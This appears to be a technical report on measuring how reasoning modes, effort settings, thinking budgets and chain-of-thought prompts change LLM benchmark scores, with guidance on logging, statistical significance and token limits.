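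Effort can also change more than reasoning. On Claude models it affects every token in the reply, including tool calls, and a model at low effort tends to make fewer calls. In a test that requires searching the web or running code, lower effort could reduce the score because the model looked at less evidence. On some OpenAI models, effort also affects whether a tester can set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. GPT-5.5 and later models reject a temperature setting if effort is unset, so Inspect drops it from the request and logs a warning, but Inspect does send the temperature when effort is "none". A tester who requests temperature 0 in one run with effort unset and another with "none" could easily miss that it applied only to the second, the run without reasoning.

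Thinking budgets and total output limits are both ceilings. OpenAI's output limit covers reasoning and the visible answer together, so a model can reach it before writing any answer. OpenAI suggests leaving at least 25,000 tokens for both when developers first try its reasoning models. Anthropic also counts thinking towards its output limit, and warns that Claude is more likely to reach that limit at high effort and above. A tester who keeps a 4,096-token limit from an older benchmark and raises the effort may see the score fall simply because more replies end without an answer. Preet and colleagues avoided this for models with a separate reasoning channel by setting the limit to the thinking budget plus a fixed 4,096 tokens for the rest of the reply.

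Testers will less often be able to cap reasoning tokens separately from the rest of the output. Anthropic and Google have both deprecated token budgets in favour of effort levels, and Claude models from 4.7 onwards no longer accept token budgets. For those models, b records an effort instruction, and testers have to measure the number of tokens used after the run.

### What the token logs add

Preet and colleagues checked the logged number of reasoning tokens on every question for models run with a setting they called "nothink", which requested no reasoning. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 used none, but GPT-5 used reasoning tokens on 18.2% of questions, averaging 1,369 tokens on those.

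GPT-5 reasoned on only 18.2% of the questions, but it averaged 1,369 reasoning tokens on those, more than twice the 590 that GPT-5.4 averaged over all its questions at a medium budget. Averaged over all the questions, GPT-5's figure is about 249 tokens (0.182 × 1,369). That average hides how unevenly the model reasoned, so the count for each question is worth keeping.

The request may have failed because, according to Microsoft's page, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 don't support "none". Gemini 2.5 Pro had no setting that suppressed reasoning either. Preet and colleagues therefore left GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro out of their comparison of reasoning on and off, and used them only to compare budgets. Without the logs, they would have had no reason to treat GPT-5's "nothink" score differently from GPT-5.4's.

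The logs also show that the models used little of their reasoning budget. At the medium setting, which allowed 8,192 reasoning tokens, average use ranged from 590 tokens (7%) for GPT-5.4 to 1,611 (20%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Preet and colleagues conclude that the budget did not limit the models. That is probably right for most questions, but even with an average of 1,611, a small number of hard questions could have reached the limit, and those may be the ones where more reasoning would have helped. Counting the replies that the limit cut short would show whether this happened.

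Some evidence suggests that the smallest budget had an effect. When the researchers raised it from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, average use rose by 342 to 788 tokens per question, depending on the model. Either the lower limit had cut some reasoning short, or the new setting made the models reason longer in some other way. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 406 tokens at the lower setting, so raising the limit can increase use even when the average is well below it.

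### Reasoning in the visible answer

A log can also show zero reasoning tokens even when the model has written out a long solution. Inspect and similar programs identify reasoning by where it appears, such as in a separate field or between markers. If the model works through the problem in its visible answer, as Qwen3-8B did in the reply that left its reasoning block empty, these programs count that text as ordinary output.

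Models that developers label "Instruct" are supposed to answer without writing out long reasoning first. In *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, the AI writer Benjamin Marie (2026) reports that one of them, Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507, scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME than the first Qwen3 version with thinking off. But it wrote thousands of tokens before answering, including false starts and self-questioning. A table that listed both models as "non-reasoning" would make the whole gain look like better direct answers.

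*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* measured the same behaviour more systematically. It compared Qwen3-8B with reasoning off to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a reasoning mode. The older model averaged 1,729 tokens per problem on AIME, and Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the averages were 775 and 1,365. The researchers also counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which tend to appear when a model reconsiders a step. The older model used none of them on any of the three benchmarks. On AIME, Qwen3-8B used them 12,184 times with reasoning on and 184 times with it off, a drop of more than 98%, while the amount of text fell by only 64%. Most of the remaining text was probably ordinary working, with much less of the backtracking typical of trained reasoning.

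The researchers then had another language model classify the replies from three sizes of Qwen3. With reasoning off, it found reasoning in the visible text of 92% to 100% of the replies. The AIME prompt shown in the paper asks the model to "reason step by step", and the classifier counted any chain of thought as reasoning, so a model that followed the prompt would be counted even if the switch worked. The older model's 1,729 tokens would probably count as reasoning too. The test therefore mainly compares trained reasoning with prompted chain of thought.

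Training a hybrid model can itself cause the leak. The same researchers trained three models from one starting point, using examples with reasoning, examples without it, or a mixture. On MATH-500, the model trained only on examples without reasoning wrote 430 tokens per answer and never used the reconsidering words. The mixed model with reasoning off wrote 2,971 tokens per answer and used those words 64,622 times in total. It also got 77% of the problems right, against 53% for the model trained without reasoning. On AIME, however, the mixed model's answers with reasoning off were short, averaging 854 tokens, and used only one such word in total. A mode's behavior on one benchmark is therefore not a reliable guide to its behavior on another.

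Models seem to show less working on tests of knowledge than on competition mathematics. In *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B used about one word of reconsideration per fifty answers on MMLU. Its answers averaged 265 tokens, which is still far more than the single letter a multiple-choice question needs. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Qwen3-4B averaged 5,022 tokens on AIME with reasoning off. The papers had different set-ups, but that alone is unlikely to explain a nineteenfold difference.

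Further training can change what a model's "off" setting does. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) studied three small open hybrid models after further training with reasoning off. Many of the trained versions did better on competition mathematics in that mode. They asked how much of the gain came from reasoning behaviour that the original model already had with reasoning on.

The researchers recorded the original model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass forward, with reasoning on and with it off. The difference between the two averages gave a direction from "off" to "on". When they pushed the original model along this direction, with reasoning still off and no further training, its accuracy gain was between 92% and 110% of the best trained version's. They then subtracted from trained versions the distance that each had moved in this direction. In nine versions that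 had both improved and moved towards "on", this removed between 42% and 79% of the gain.

Subtracting part of a model's activations might lower its score simply by damaging the model, and the altered models did repeat themselves more. But changing the activations in a random direction left accuracy essentially unchanged. Two versions had moved the other way during training and lost accuracy, and their accuracy improved when the researchers reversed that movement. Damage therefore probably doesn't explain most of the effect, at least in models of this size. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from interventions on weights, activations and attention heads, the parts of a layer that relate tokens to each other. A developer who reports a higher score "without thinking" for a new version may have improved the model's direct answers or moved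 some of its reasoning into the visible answer.

### What to log

To establish which condition a model was tested in, a tester needs a log of the exact model version, the full prompt and the output limit. The log should also include the effort level the tester chose, the value the software sent and the software's version, since Inspect can convert the chosen level into a different value. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, the log also needs to show whether "pro" mode was on, because this mode does more work on each question and is independent of the effort level.

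These entries describe the request. To establish what the model did, the tester needs the number of reasoning tokens on each question, the text and length of the visible answer, and the reason the reply ended. A reply with no reasoning tokens is a direct answer if the visible text is a single letter, but a written-out chain of thought if 900 tokens of algebra come before the letter, whatever the setting was called. A positive count means the model used trained reasoning on that question. If the reply ended at the output limit, a wrong or missing answer may reflect the limit more than the model's ability.

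When a developer hides the reasoning, as OpenAI does, the log contains its length in tokens but not its content. A count of 1,000 tokens could come from a model working through a proof, checking an answer it reached in the first fifty, or repeating itself. Counts from different companies are also hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently.

Preet and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to explain why reasoning helped GPT-5.4 about six times as much as Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that some models may already do part of the work internally when they answer directly, but they couldn't confirm this from token counts and final answers, the only data they had. Token counts are even harder to interpret in pro mode. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, the reported usage combines the tokens from all the work behind the final answer, so a total of 20,000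 might come from one long chain or from several shorter attempts.

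## Experiments that change only the prompt

A researcher can change a model's reasoning mode through the prompt alone. The model answers the same questions twice, once with instructions to give only the answer and once with instructions to write out steps first. The model is the same in both runs, so differences in training can't explain a difference in scores. Below, "gain" means the score with prompted chain of thought minus the score with a direct answer, in percentage points.

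### Gains by type of task

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) pooled 1,218 of these comparisons. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences held that year and found 110 that had tried both kinds of prompt on the same model and dataset. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, from commonsense questions to text classification, they raised the average only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

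Published results may overstate gains, since a prompt that works is easier to publish than one that doesn't. The researchers therefore also ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. None of the models had trained reasoning. These are the average scores:

| Type of task | Direct answer | Prompted chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
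| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning (such as solving a murder mystery) | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

This is roughly the pattern one would expect from the theory of serial computation. But the averages hide large differences between datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, writing out steps raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 18.5% to 85.4%. On GPQA, which the researchers counted as mathematical, the 14 models averaged about 24% with either prompt. Guessing would give 25% on its four-option questions, so those runs could hardly have revealed a gain.

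Sprague and colleagues tested whether written steps help models plan a solution or carry it out. They had models write a short computer program for each GSM8K problem and then state the program's result. Llama 3.1 8B got 19.6% right when it stated the result at once, 78.7% when it worked through its program step by step, and 20.1% when it answered directly with no program. This model, at least, evidently needed the written steps to do the arithmetic, not to decide which operations to perform. On a version of the test with larger numbers, running the program in a real interpreter gave 57.9% correct, against 32.4% for ordinary chain of thought. The results were less clear on FOLIO, a dataset of logic problems, where none of the methods beat direct answering for Llama 3.1 8B.

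### The equals sign in MMLU

Some of MMLU's questions need calculation as well as knowledge. Sprague and colleagues looked for a simple sign of which questions benefit from written steps and settled on whether the question or the model's written-out reply contains an equals sign. GPT-4o gained 4.2 points on MMLU. Questions with an equals sign made up 10.3% of the test and contributed 2.4 of those points, and the rest of the test contributed 1.8. Dividing each contribution by its share of the questions gives the gain within each group:

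with an equals sign: 2.4 ÷ 0.103 ≈ 23 points

without one: 1.8 ÷ 0.897 ≈ 2 points.

The paper reports that as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU came from questions with the sign, which is near the top of the range for the 14 models. The median share was about 62%, with 100% for Qwen 2 7B and 9.8% for Llama 2 7B.

The split depends partly on what the model did, because the sign can appear in the reply. The same question can fall into different groups if one model writes an equation and another reasons in words. The split is therefore more useful for describing where the gains arose than for predicting them in an untested model.

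The mix of questions helps explain why the gap between two modes varies so much across benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, 44.1% of the questions involved an equals sign for GPT-4o, and the model gained 17.7 points. If its gains had stayed at 23 points on questions with the sign and 2 points on the rest, it would have gained about 11 points overall (0.441 × 23 + 0.559 × 2). The remainder came from larger gains within the groups, nearly all of it on questions with the sign.

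### Average accuracy and consistency

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton School, used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The researchers asked a model each question 25 times under each prompt, whereas most benchmark runs ask each question once. One prompt ended with "Think step by step." and another with "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer."

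For five models without trained reasoning, average gains ranged from 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7 points, whereas a model of that name had scored about 25% on GPQA with either prompt in Sprague and colleagues' runs. The two experiments used different prompts and methods for reading answers, and the earlier scores were close to guessing, which may indicate a problem with that set-up. Either way, the measured effect of chain of thought on GPQA varies across models and experiments.

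Meincke and colleagues also measured consistency, as the share of questions that a model got right in all 25 trials. This share rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change significantly for GPT-4o, and fell for the other three models. It fell by 17.2 points, or 34 of the 198 questions, for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest rise in average accuracy, but it got fewer questions right in all 25 trials.

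These results are compatible because a single wrong answer breaks a perfect record. If a model has probability p of getting a question right on each independent trial, its chance of answering correctly in all 25 trials is p²⁵. In a hypothetical test with two questions, a model that answers directly always gets the easy one right and gets the hard one right 20% of the time, so its average is 60%. With written steps, it gets the easy one right 95% of the time and the hard one 70%, so its average rises to 82.5%. But its chance of a perfect record on the easy question drops from 1 to 0.95²⁵, or about 0.28, and it still has almost no chance of one on the hard question.

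The slips may happen because a longer reply involves more random choices, and so more chances to go wrong on a question the model could have answered at once, but this is only a guess. The average estimates how many questions a model will get right on a typical run. Anyone who relies on getting the same answer every time also needs the consistency figure, which can't be measured from a single run.

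The same prompts had little effect on the average accuracy of three models with trained reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gained 2.9 and 3.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3 points, and the share of questions it answered correctly in all 25 trials fell by 13.1 points. Asking for steps made these models take 20% to 80% longer to reply, so the instruction did change how they worked.

### Eight prompts under one procedure

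Prompt studies usually differ in models, wording and methods of extracting answers, so their gains are hard to compare. Preet and colleagues designed *ReasonLab* to hold these constant. They ran eight prompts on ten multiple-choice datasets in medicine, physics, competition mathematics, industrial sensors and general knowledge. Each model gave one reply per question, at temperature 0.

Every prompt asked for the final answer in the same structured format. A single program extracted the last such answer from each reply. If it found none, it queried the model again, up to three attempts in total.

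Twelve test configurations received all eight prompts. Eight of them were Llama, Mistral and Granite models from which the researchers requested no reasoning. The other four were GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models that already reasoned before answering. The table gives each prompt's gain over a direct prompt that asked only for the answer's letter:

| Prompt | What the model does before answering | Gain without reasoning | Gain when already reasoning |
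|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Analogical | writes and solves three similar problems | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Plan-and-Solve | makes a plan, then follows it | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Chain of thought | thinks step by step | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Chain of thought, expert | does so as a "reliability engineer" | +4.25 | −0.50 |
| Chain of thought, inductive | reasons inductively, step by step | +3.92 | −0.17 |
| Self-Generate | writes a background document | −1.09 | −2.95 |
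| Prompt-Repeat | reads the question several times | −1.15 | −0.39 |

The gains are averages of paired differences. For each model and dataset, the researchers took the difference between the two prompts' scores on the same questions. Eight models and ten datasets gave 80 pairs, and chain of thought scored higher in 59 of them.

The two prompts need to be compared on the same configurations because the researchers also ran the direct prompt on 15 others, many of them stronger. The direct prompt averaged 60.79% over everything it ran on, and chain of thought averaged about 58.7% over its 120 combinations of model and dataset. A reader who compared those two averages would conclude that chain of thought lowers scores by about two points.

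Without trained reasoning, the five prompts that ask for reasoning all helped by similar amounts, with no significant differences among them. Preet and colleagues suggest that all five work by getting the model to derive an answer before committing to one. Plain chain of thought added 4.41 points, close to the 4.2 that Sprague and colleagues found on knowledge tests, which make up much of *ReasonLab*. But the 4.41 is an average that weights each dataset equally, so 30 competition mathematics problems count as much as 779 questions about medicines, and choosing different datasets would change the result.

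On the four configurations that already reasoned, no technique beat direct prompting. Six techniques scored between 0.14 and 0.51 points lower, which is within the range of chance, while Self-Generate's drop of 2.95 points was too large to attribute to chance. The six small differences don't prove that those techniques have no effect. For chain of thought, however, the 95% interval calculated from the reported p-value extends only about one point either side of zero, which rules out an effect close to the gain of 4.41 points.

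It is less certain that the existing reasoning is the cause. The models in the two groups differ in age, training and ability as well as in reasoning mode, and Meincke and colleagues also compared different models. A cleaner test would use both prompts on one hybrid model, with its reasoning on and then off. The four configurations averaged 70.84% with the direct prompt, so a lack of room for improvement is unlikely to be the explanation.

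### Tasks where written steps lower scores

A small average gain from written reasoning steps can hide tasks on which those steps make models do worse. To find such tasks without testing every benchmark, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, drew on psychology to choose six kinds of task on which deliberation makes people do worse. They reasoned that if the structure of a task causes people to fail, models that share the relevant traits may fail on it too.

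In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, chain-of-thought prompting significantly lowered model performance on three of the six tasks: implicit statistical learning, in which the test taker picks up a pattern from examples without being told the rule; visual recognition; and classification where the pattern has exceptions. In the classification task, written steps could mislead the model. Suppose nine of ten red objects in a set of examples belong to group A and one belongs to group B. A model that writes down "red objects belong to A" and applies that rule will misclassify the exception, even if it would have matched that object to the earlier example had it answered at once.

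Half of the tasks showed no significant drop, so human failure on a task does not reliably predict a drop in models. It still seems a useful guide to where drops might occur, since none of the five task types declined on average in Sprague and colleagues' runs on ordinary benchmarks.

An unclear prompt can also cause a drop. In MuSR Team Allocations, one dataset in those runs, a model must assign the people in a story to jobs. Written steps lowered the scores of 10 of the 14 models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, which fell from 55.2% to 48.8%. When the researchers added a worked example to the prompt, written steps instead raised that model's score from 54.4% to 90.0%. They retested seven of those 10 models with an example, and four now gained from written steps. Sprague and colleagues think the final step was unclear in the original prompt and the example clarified it. The models may have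 reasoned adequately but misunderstood how to turn their reasoning into an answer.

Later papers report that reasoning can hurt performance on other kinds of task, but they study trained reasoning, so they do not replicate Liu and colleagues' experiment. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped on questions about what a speaker means but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tested operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognizing palindromes with reasoning on, while Gemma4-31B scored about the same in both modes on tasks where its scores were nearly perfect.

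*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often when they reasoned longer on questions about what other people believe. The questions that took longer may have been harder, but the paper also found that limiting the reasoning reduced these failures.

### What else changes with the prompt

A request for written steps also makes the reply longer, so the extra text might help regardless of its content. In the comparisons above, Llama 3.1 8B did no better when it wrote a whole program before answering than when it answered directly. Self-Generate made models write a background document, and their scores fell slightly. Prompt-Repeat lengthened the question instead of the reply and didn't help either. (Preet and colleagues describe its 1.15-point loss as not significant, but they report a p-value of 0.017.) Along with Wei and colleagues' rows of dots,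 these results suggest that the gain depends on working through the problem. They are imperfect controls because none exactly matches the length of a chain of thought, and a wrong background document could mislead a model.

Longer replies also use more computation. GPT-4o's answers to GSM8K began about 28 characters into the reply with the direct prompt and about 1,035 characters in with written steps. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for instance by combining the answers to several direct prompts. This objection is important for a company deciding how to spend a fixed budget, but less so for a researcher who only wants to know how far scores from two modes differ.

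Prompting a model to write out steps also changes where its answer appears and what form it takes. If the program that extracts answers misses some of them as a result, the mode can appear to affect accuracy more than it does. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 89.8% when it answered directly and 84.6% when it wrote out steps. The program found no answer in 0.1% of the direct replies and 4.6% of the replies with steps. If those replies were counted as wrong, they could explain most of the 5.2-point drop.

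The risk is greater for prompts that produce several answers. Self-Analogical, the most successful of the eight prompts in *ReasonLab*, has the model write three practice problems in the same format as the real one. It scored 52.96% when the program read the last answer in each reply. Changing one line of code to read the first answer instead would have lowered the score to 22.50%.

The direct prompt needs as much scrutiny as the one that asks for reasoning. Many models write out steps unprompted, so telling them to answer directly removes work they would otherwise show. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested this on ChatGPT models, which had started to write out their working unprompted on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. When asked for "the shortest possible answer", the models did worse but still solved most of the puzzles.

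Three conditions are therefore more informative than two. Let D be the score under an instruction to answer directly, N the score with no instruction and C the score under a request for steps. Then

C − D = (C − N) + (N − D).

The first term is the gain from requesting working, compared with the model's usual behaviour, and the second is the loss from forbidding it. With invented scores of D = 40%, N = 50% and C = 52%, a paper could report a gain of 12 points from chain of thought, although a user who added "think step by step" to an ordinary question would gain only two. Meincke and colleagues included a condition with neither instruction and found that most replies contained brief working anyway. That condition also dropped the required answer format, so it differs from the others in two respects. *ReasonLab* had no such condition, and its gain of 4.41 points is relative to models told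 to give only a letter.

If a model has trained reasoning, an instruction to answer directly may shorten the visible reply while the model still reasons in a separate channel. Comparing this prompt with one that asks for steps then measures what the request for steps adds to trained reasoning. The result provides little evidence of how well the model would do without reasoning.

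## Experiments that switch reasoning on or change its budget

To find out how well a reasoning model does without its reasoning, a tester has to switch the reasoning off and leave the prompt unchanged. The tester can also keep reasoning on and change its budget, which is how much reasoning the model may use. Switching reasoning on raises some scores by more than ten points and others hardly at all. Giving a larger budget to a model that already reasons often changes the score by two points or less, which can be hard to distinguish from noise.

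### How large a difference has to be

A model that answers the same questions twice in the same mode will usually get slightly different scores, because its answers are partly random. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, ran one prompt three times with the same settings and got scores from 0.508 to 0.603. If they had changed the mode between two of those runs, they could easily have attributed a difference of nearly 0.1 to the change.

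When both modes answer the same questions, McNemar's test can check whether this kind of noise explains a gain. Suppose reasoning turns g wrong answers into right ones and l right answers into wrong ones, for a net gain of g − l questions. If the mode made no difference, each of the g + l changed answers would be equally likely to go either way. The probability that all the changes go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, for six changes and about 6% for five. Researchers usually require a probability below 5%, so a net change of fewer than six questions can't be statistically significant, however long the benchmark is. When many answers change in both directions, the net gain has to exceed about 1.96 × √(g + l).

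### Switching reasoning on

Preet and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on the direct prompt with reasoning off and with reasoning at their medium setting. Its score rose from 61.20% to 73.94% on 4,348 questions, a gain of 12.74 points, or about 554 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 68.11% to 70.22% on 3,569 questions, a gain the paper reports as 2.10 points, or about 75 questions.

Noise can't explain GPT-5.4's gain. Even if reasoning had changed as many of the model's answers as the two scores allow, noise would account for a net gain of only about 104 questions. Noise could explain Claude's net gain of 75 questions only if one mode was right and the other wrong on more than 41% of the questions. Two Llama models in the same study differed in this way on only 26%, so Claude's gain is probably real too. However, it is close to the smallest difference the study can detect, which Preet and colleagues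 put at roughly two points.

GPT-5.4 therefore gained about six times as much as Claude Sonnet 4 from the same change. Claude still had 32 points to gain, so a lack of room to improve can't explain the difference. Some models might do part of the work internally, as Preet and colleagues suggest. Claude may also have written some of its reasoning in its visible reply, which a count of reasoning tokens doesn't include.

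The two models also gained at different budgets. GPT-5.4 scored 73.37% at the low setting, so the smallest budget accounted for 12.17 points of its 12.74-point gain. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.11% at the low setting, the same as with reasoning off, even though it used reasoning tokens. It gained two points at the medium setting, so a tester who compared only "off" with "low" would conclude that reasoning does nothing for it.

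Switching reasoning on was enough to change GPT-5.4's rank. With reasoning off, it scored about the same as Mistral Large and 2.35 points below Llama 4 Maverick, neither of which used reasoning. With medium reasoning, it had the highest score of the 18 test configurations that answered all 4,348 questions.

Schmidt (2026), in *ActuBench*, made the same comparison for six models on 100 multiple-choice questions about actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance and pensions. The prompt told the models to reply with only a letter, so those with reasoning off had little opportunity to show any working. Turning reasoning on raised scores by about 3.5 points on average, at about two and a half times the cost. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 85% to 98%, most of the other models gained between one and four points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost two. Without Opus 4.6, the average gain falls to about 1.6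 points:

(6 × 3.5 − 13) ÷ 5 = 1.6.

Opus 4.6 made 15 mistakes with reasoning off and 2 with it on. At most, reasoning corrected 15 answers and spoiled 2, and even that split would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The smaller changes cannot pass the test because each involves fewer than six questions, so the drop in Gemini 2.5 Flash's score is weak evidence that reasoning hurts it.

Two features of the experiment affect the average of 3.5. One of the six models is Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning Preet and colleagues couldn't switch off, so its two results may compare different amounts of reasoning. Schmidt also started with 200 questions and kept the 100 that were hardest for the evaluated models. If the models answered nearly all the discarded questions correctly in both modes, the average gain over all 200 would have been about half as large.

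### The same switch with different prompts

Fox and colleagues tested whether a language model can notice when a doctor's note leaves out something from the consultation. The model read a transcript and a note, then scored the note. The researchers removed one fact from each of 131 notes and had the model score both the complete and incomplete versions. They measured the share of pairs in which the incomplete note got the lower score, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. A hospital couldn't use the model this way, because it would have only one version of each note.

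They ran four prompts without reasoning and again at high reasoning effort, without changing a character of the wording:

| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to check the note | 0.570 | 0.670 | +0.101 (0.048 to 0.153) |
| The same, plus a list of facts to look for | 0.634 | 0.699 | +0.065 (−0.016 to 0.145) |
| Careful hand-written prompt with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 | +0.013 (−0.047 to 0.071) |
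| Prompt written by an optimization program | 0.546 | 0.669 | +0.123 (0.059 to 0.189) |

Only the first and last changes are clearly larger than noise. The model and the notes were the same throughout, so the value of reasoning evidently also depends on the prompt. The hand-written prompt's large lead over the optimizer's prompt disappeared when reasoning was turned on.

The optimizer's prompt instructs the model to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. This uses output tokens, which were limited to 1,024 in the runs without reasoning and 12,000 in the runs with it. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of reasoning and a higher output limit, and either could have produced much of the gain.

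The optimizer had also compared its candidate prompts without reasoning and under the smaller limit, the condition in which this prompt worked worst. Fox and colleagues point out that this choice of test condition largely determined what the search seemed to find. On single notes, the prompt without reasoning caught 10.3% of the incomplete ones and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the complete ones. With reasoning and a majority vote over three runs, it caught 32.1% and wrongly flagged 2.1%. For anyone using the model, that difference is much bigger than 0.546 against 0.669 suggests.

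### When the "off" model is also reasoning

A comparison of models labelled "thinking" and "standard" does not always compare two modes. For *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) generated fresh problems from 44 types of task, so that models could not have memorized the answers. They report that a thinking version of Qwen3-4B scored 60.77% overall and the base model 58.63%, and conclude that extended reasoning brings limited gains.

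Their token counts suggest a different explanation. The base model averaged 6,851 output tokens per problem and the thinking version 4,453. Qwen2.5-7B, an older and larger model without a reasoning mode, averaged 787. The base Qwen3-4B is a hybrid model, so it was almost certainly reasoning as well. If so, the 2.14-point difference is between two reasoning models with different training, and it was not statistically significant.

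The larger Qwen3-30B shows the same problem. Its base and thinking versions scored 69.00% and 69.20%, and both used over 4,500 tokens per problem. The instruct version scored 70.33% with 2,062 tokens. This is evidence that shorter working can do as well on these problems, but the instruct version still used far too many tokens for a direct answer.

### Raising the budget

Preet and colleagues also increased the thinking budget from 1,024 tokens ("low") to 8,192 ("medium") for four models that were already reasoning. GPT-5 gained 0.48 points, GPT-5.4 gained 0.57, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.02 and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.10. Claude scored the same at "off" and "low", so this was also its whole gain from "off" to "medium".

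GPT-5's gain of 0.48 points amounts to about 21 of the 4,348 questions. It would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two budgets gave different results on no more than about 115 questions, or under 3%. That is unlikely, so neither this gain nor GPT-5.4's is distinguishable from noise. All four changes were positive, which would happen one time in sixteen if the budget had no effect, so a small benefit is plausible.

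These gains are small partly because the models used so little of the larger budget. The experiment measured the effect of raising the limit, not of making a model reason eight times as long. It does not show whether GPT-5.4 would have done better with 5,000 tokens of reasoning on each question, because the model used far fewer.

Scores near the maximum can also hide the effect of extra reasoning. On the BeyondBench Easy suite, a set of tasks such as sorting lists and finding averages, GPT-5-nano went from 52% at minimal reasoning to 96% at high. GPT-5 and o3 stayed near 97% throughout. They could have gained only about three points, and even halving their errors would have raised their scores by just 1.5 points. The results therefore can't show whether extra reasoning would help them on harder problems.

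GPT-5-nano's gain of 44 points may come partly from using tools more at higher effort. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-5 scores 88.39% on the same suite without tools and 97.26% with a calculator, a code interpreter and web search. Its steady 97% in the reasoning comparison matches the score with tools, so the models probably had tools in those runs. Tools also raise GPT-5-nano's score, from 58.33% to 96.19%.

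Srivastava and colleagues report that extra reasoning improved o3's score by no more than four points on any suite, while GPT-5-nano improved by 42 points. A ceiling effect can't explain why strong models gained so little on the Hard suite, which includes Sudoku and other puzzles, because o3's best reported score there is about 62%. o3 may have reasoned plenty even at its lowest setting, since Microsoft's documentation indicates that reasoning can't be turned off in OpenAI's models of that generation.

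### When scores fall at higher effort

More reasoning could in principle make a model worse, for example by leading it to abandon a correct answer. In *More reasoning tokens helps Claude, but not GPT or Gemini*, Mühlbacher (2026) reports scores on more than 150 web research tasks, in which a model has to find and weigh information online:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Low to high |
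|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.6% | 48.1% | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | not listed | 47.9% | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | not listed | 54.8% | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | not listed | 55.0% | +1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | not listed | 54.9% | +4.5 |

Mühlbacher concludes that higher effort hurts GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, has no effect on Claude Opus 4.5 and helps the two later Claude models. He suggests that most models waste the extra reasoning on doubting good findings or pursuing marginal sources, while the newer Claude models use it to find and compare better sources.

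The scores have no error bars and are too close together to support all of these conclusions. On 150 tasks, a fall of 1.5 points is about two tasks. GPT-5's scores fall at each step, but three scores in random order would do that one time in six. Sonnet 4.6's gain is about seven tasks. If each task is marked right or wrong, that gain would be statistically significant under McNemar's test only if at most one task went from right to wrong at higher effort. This gain is the most likely to be a real effect, but repeat runs would have to confirm it.

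The explanation is plausible but untested. Higher effort can change both how many searches a model makes and how long it reasons about the results, so even a confirmed gain wouldn't show which change caused it. The costs are clearer than the benefits. Opus 4.6 cost $0.24 per task at low effort and $0.55 at high effort, while GPT-5 cost $0.25 and $0.39 respectively.

### When the model runs out of tokens

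A model can score lower with too small a thinking budget than with reasoning turned off, because it may reach the limit before it gives an answer.

The effect is easy to calculate if unfinished replies score zero. Suppose a model attempts N questions, finishes F of them and gets R right. Then

accuracy = R/N = (F/N) × (R/F) = completion rate × accuracy among completed answers.

A model that finishes 80% of its answers with reasoning on and gets 90% of those right scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%. If the same model always finishes with reasoning off and gets 75% right, it scores higher with reasoning off, even though its finished answers are more accurate with reasoning on. Reasoning would give the higher score only if the model finished more than 0.75 ÷ 0.90, or about 83%, of its answers.

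The questions a model fails to finish within its token budget are likely to be the hard ones, so its accuracy among completed answers is not a reliable estimate of how it would score with unlimited tokens. Suppose a model finishes 80 of 100 questions and gets 72 right. If a larger budget lets it finish the other 20 but it gets only 8 of those right, its accuracy among completed answers falls from 90% to 80%, while its score on all 100 questions rises from 72% to 80%. A report that gave only the accuracy among completed answers would make the larger budget look harmful.

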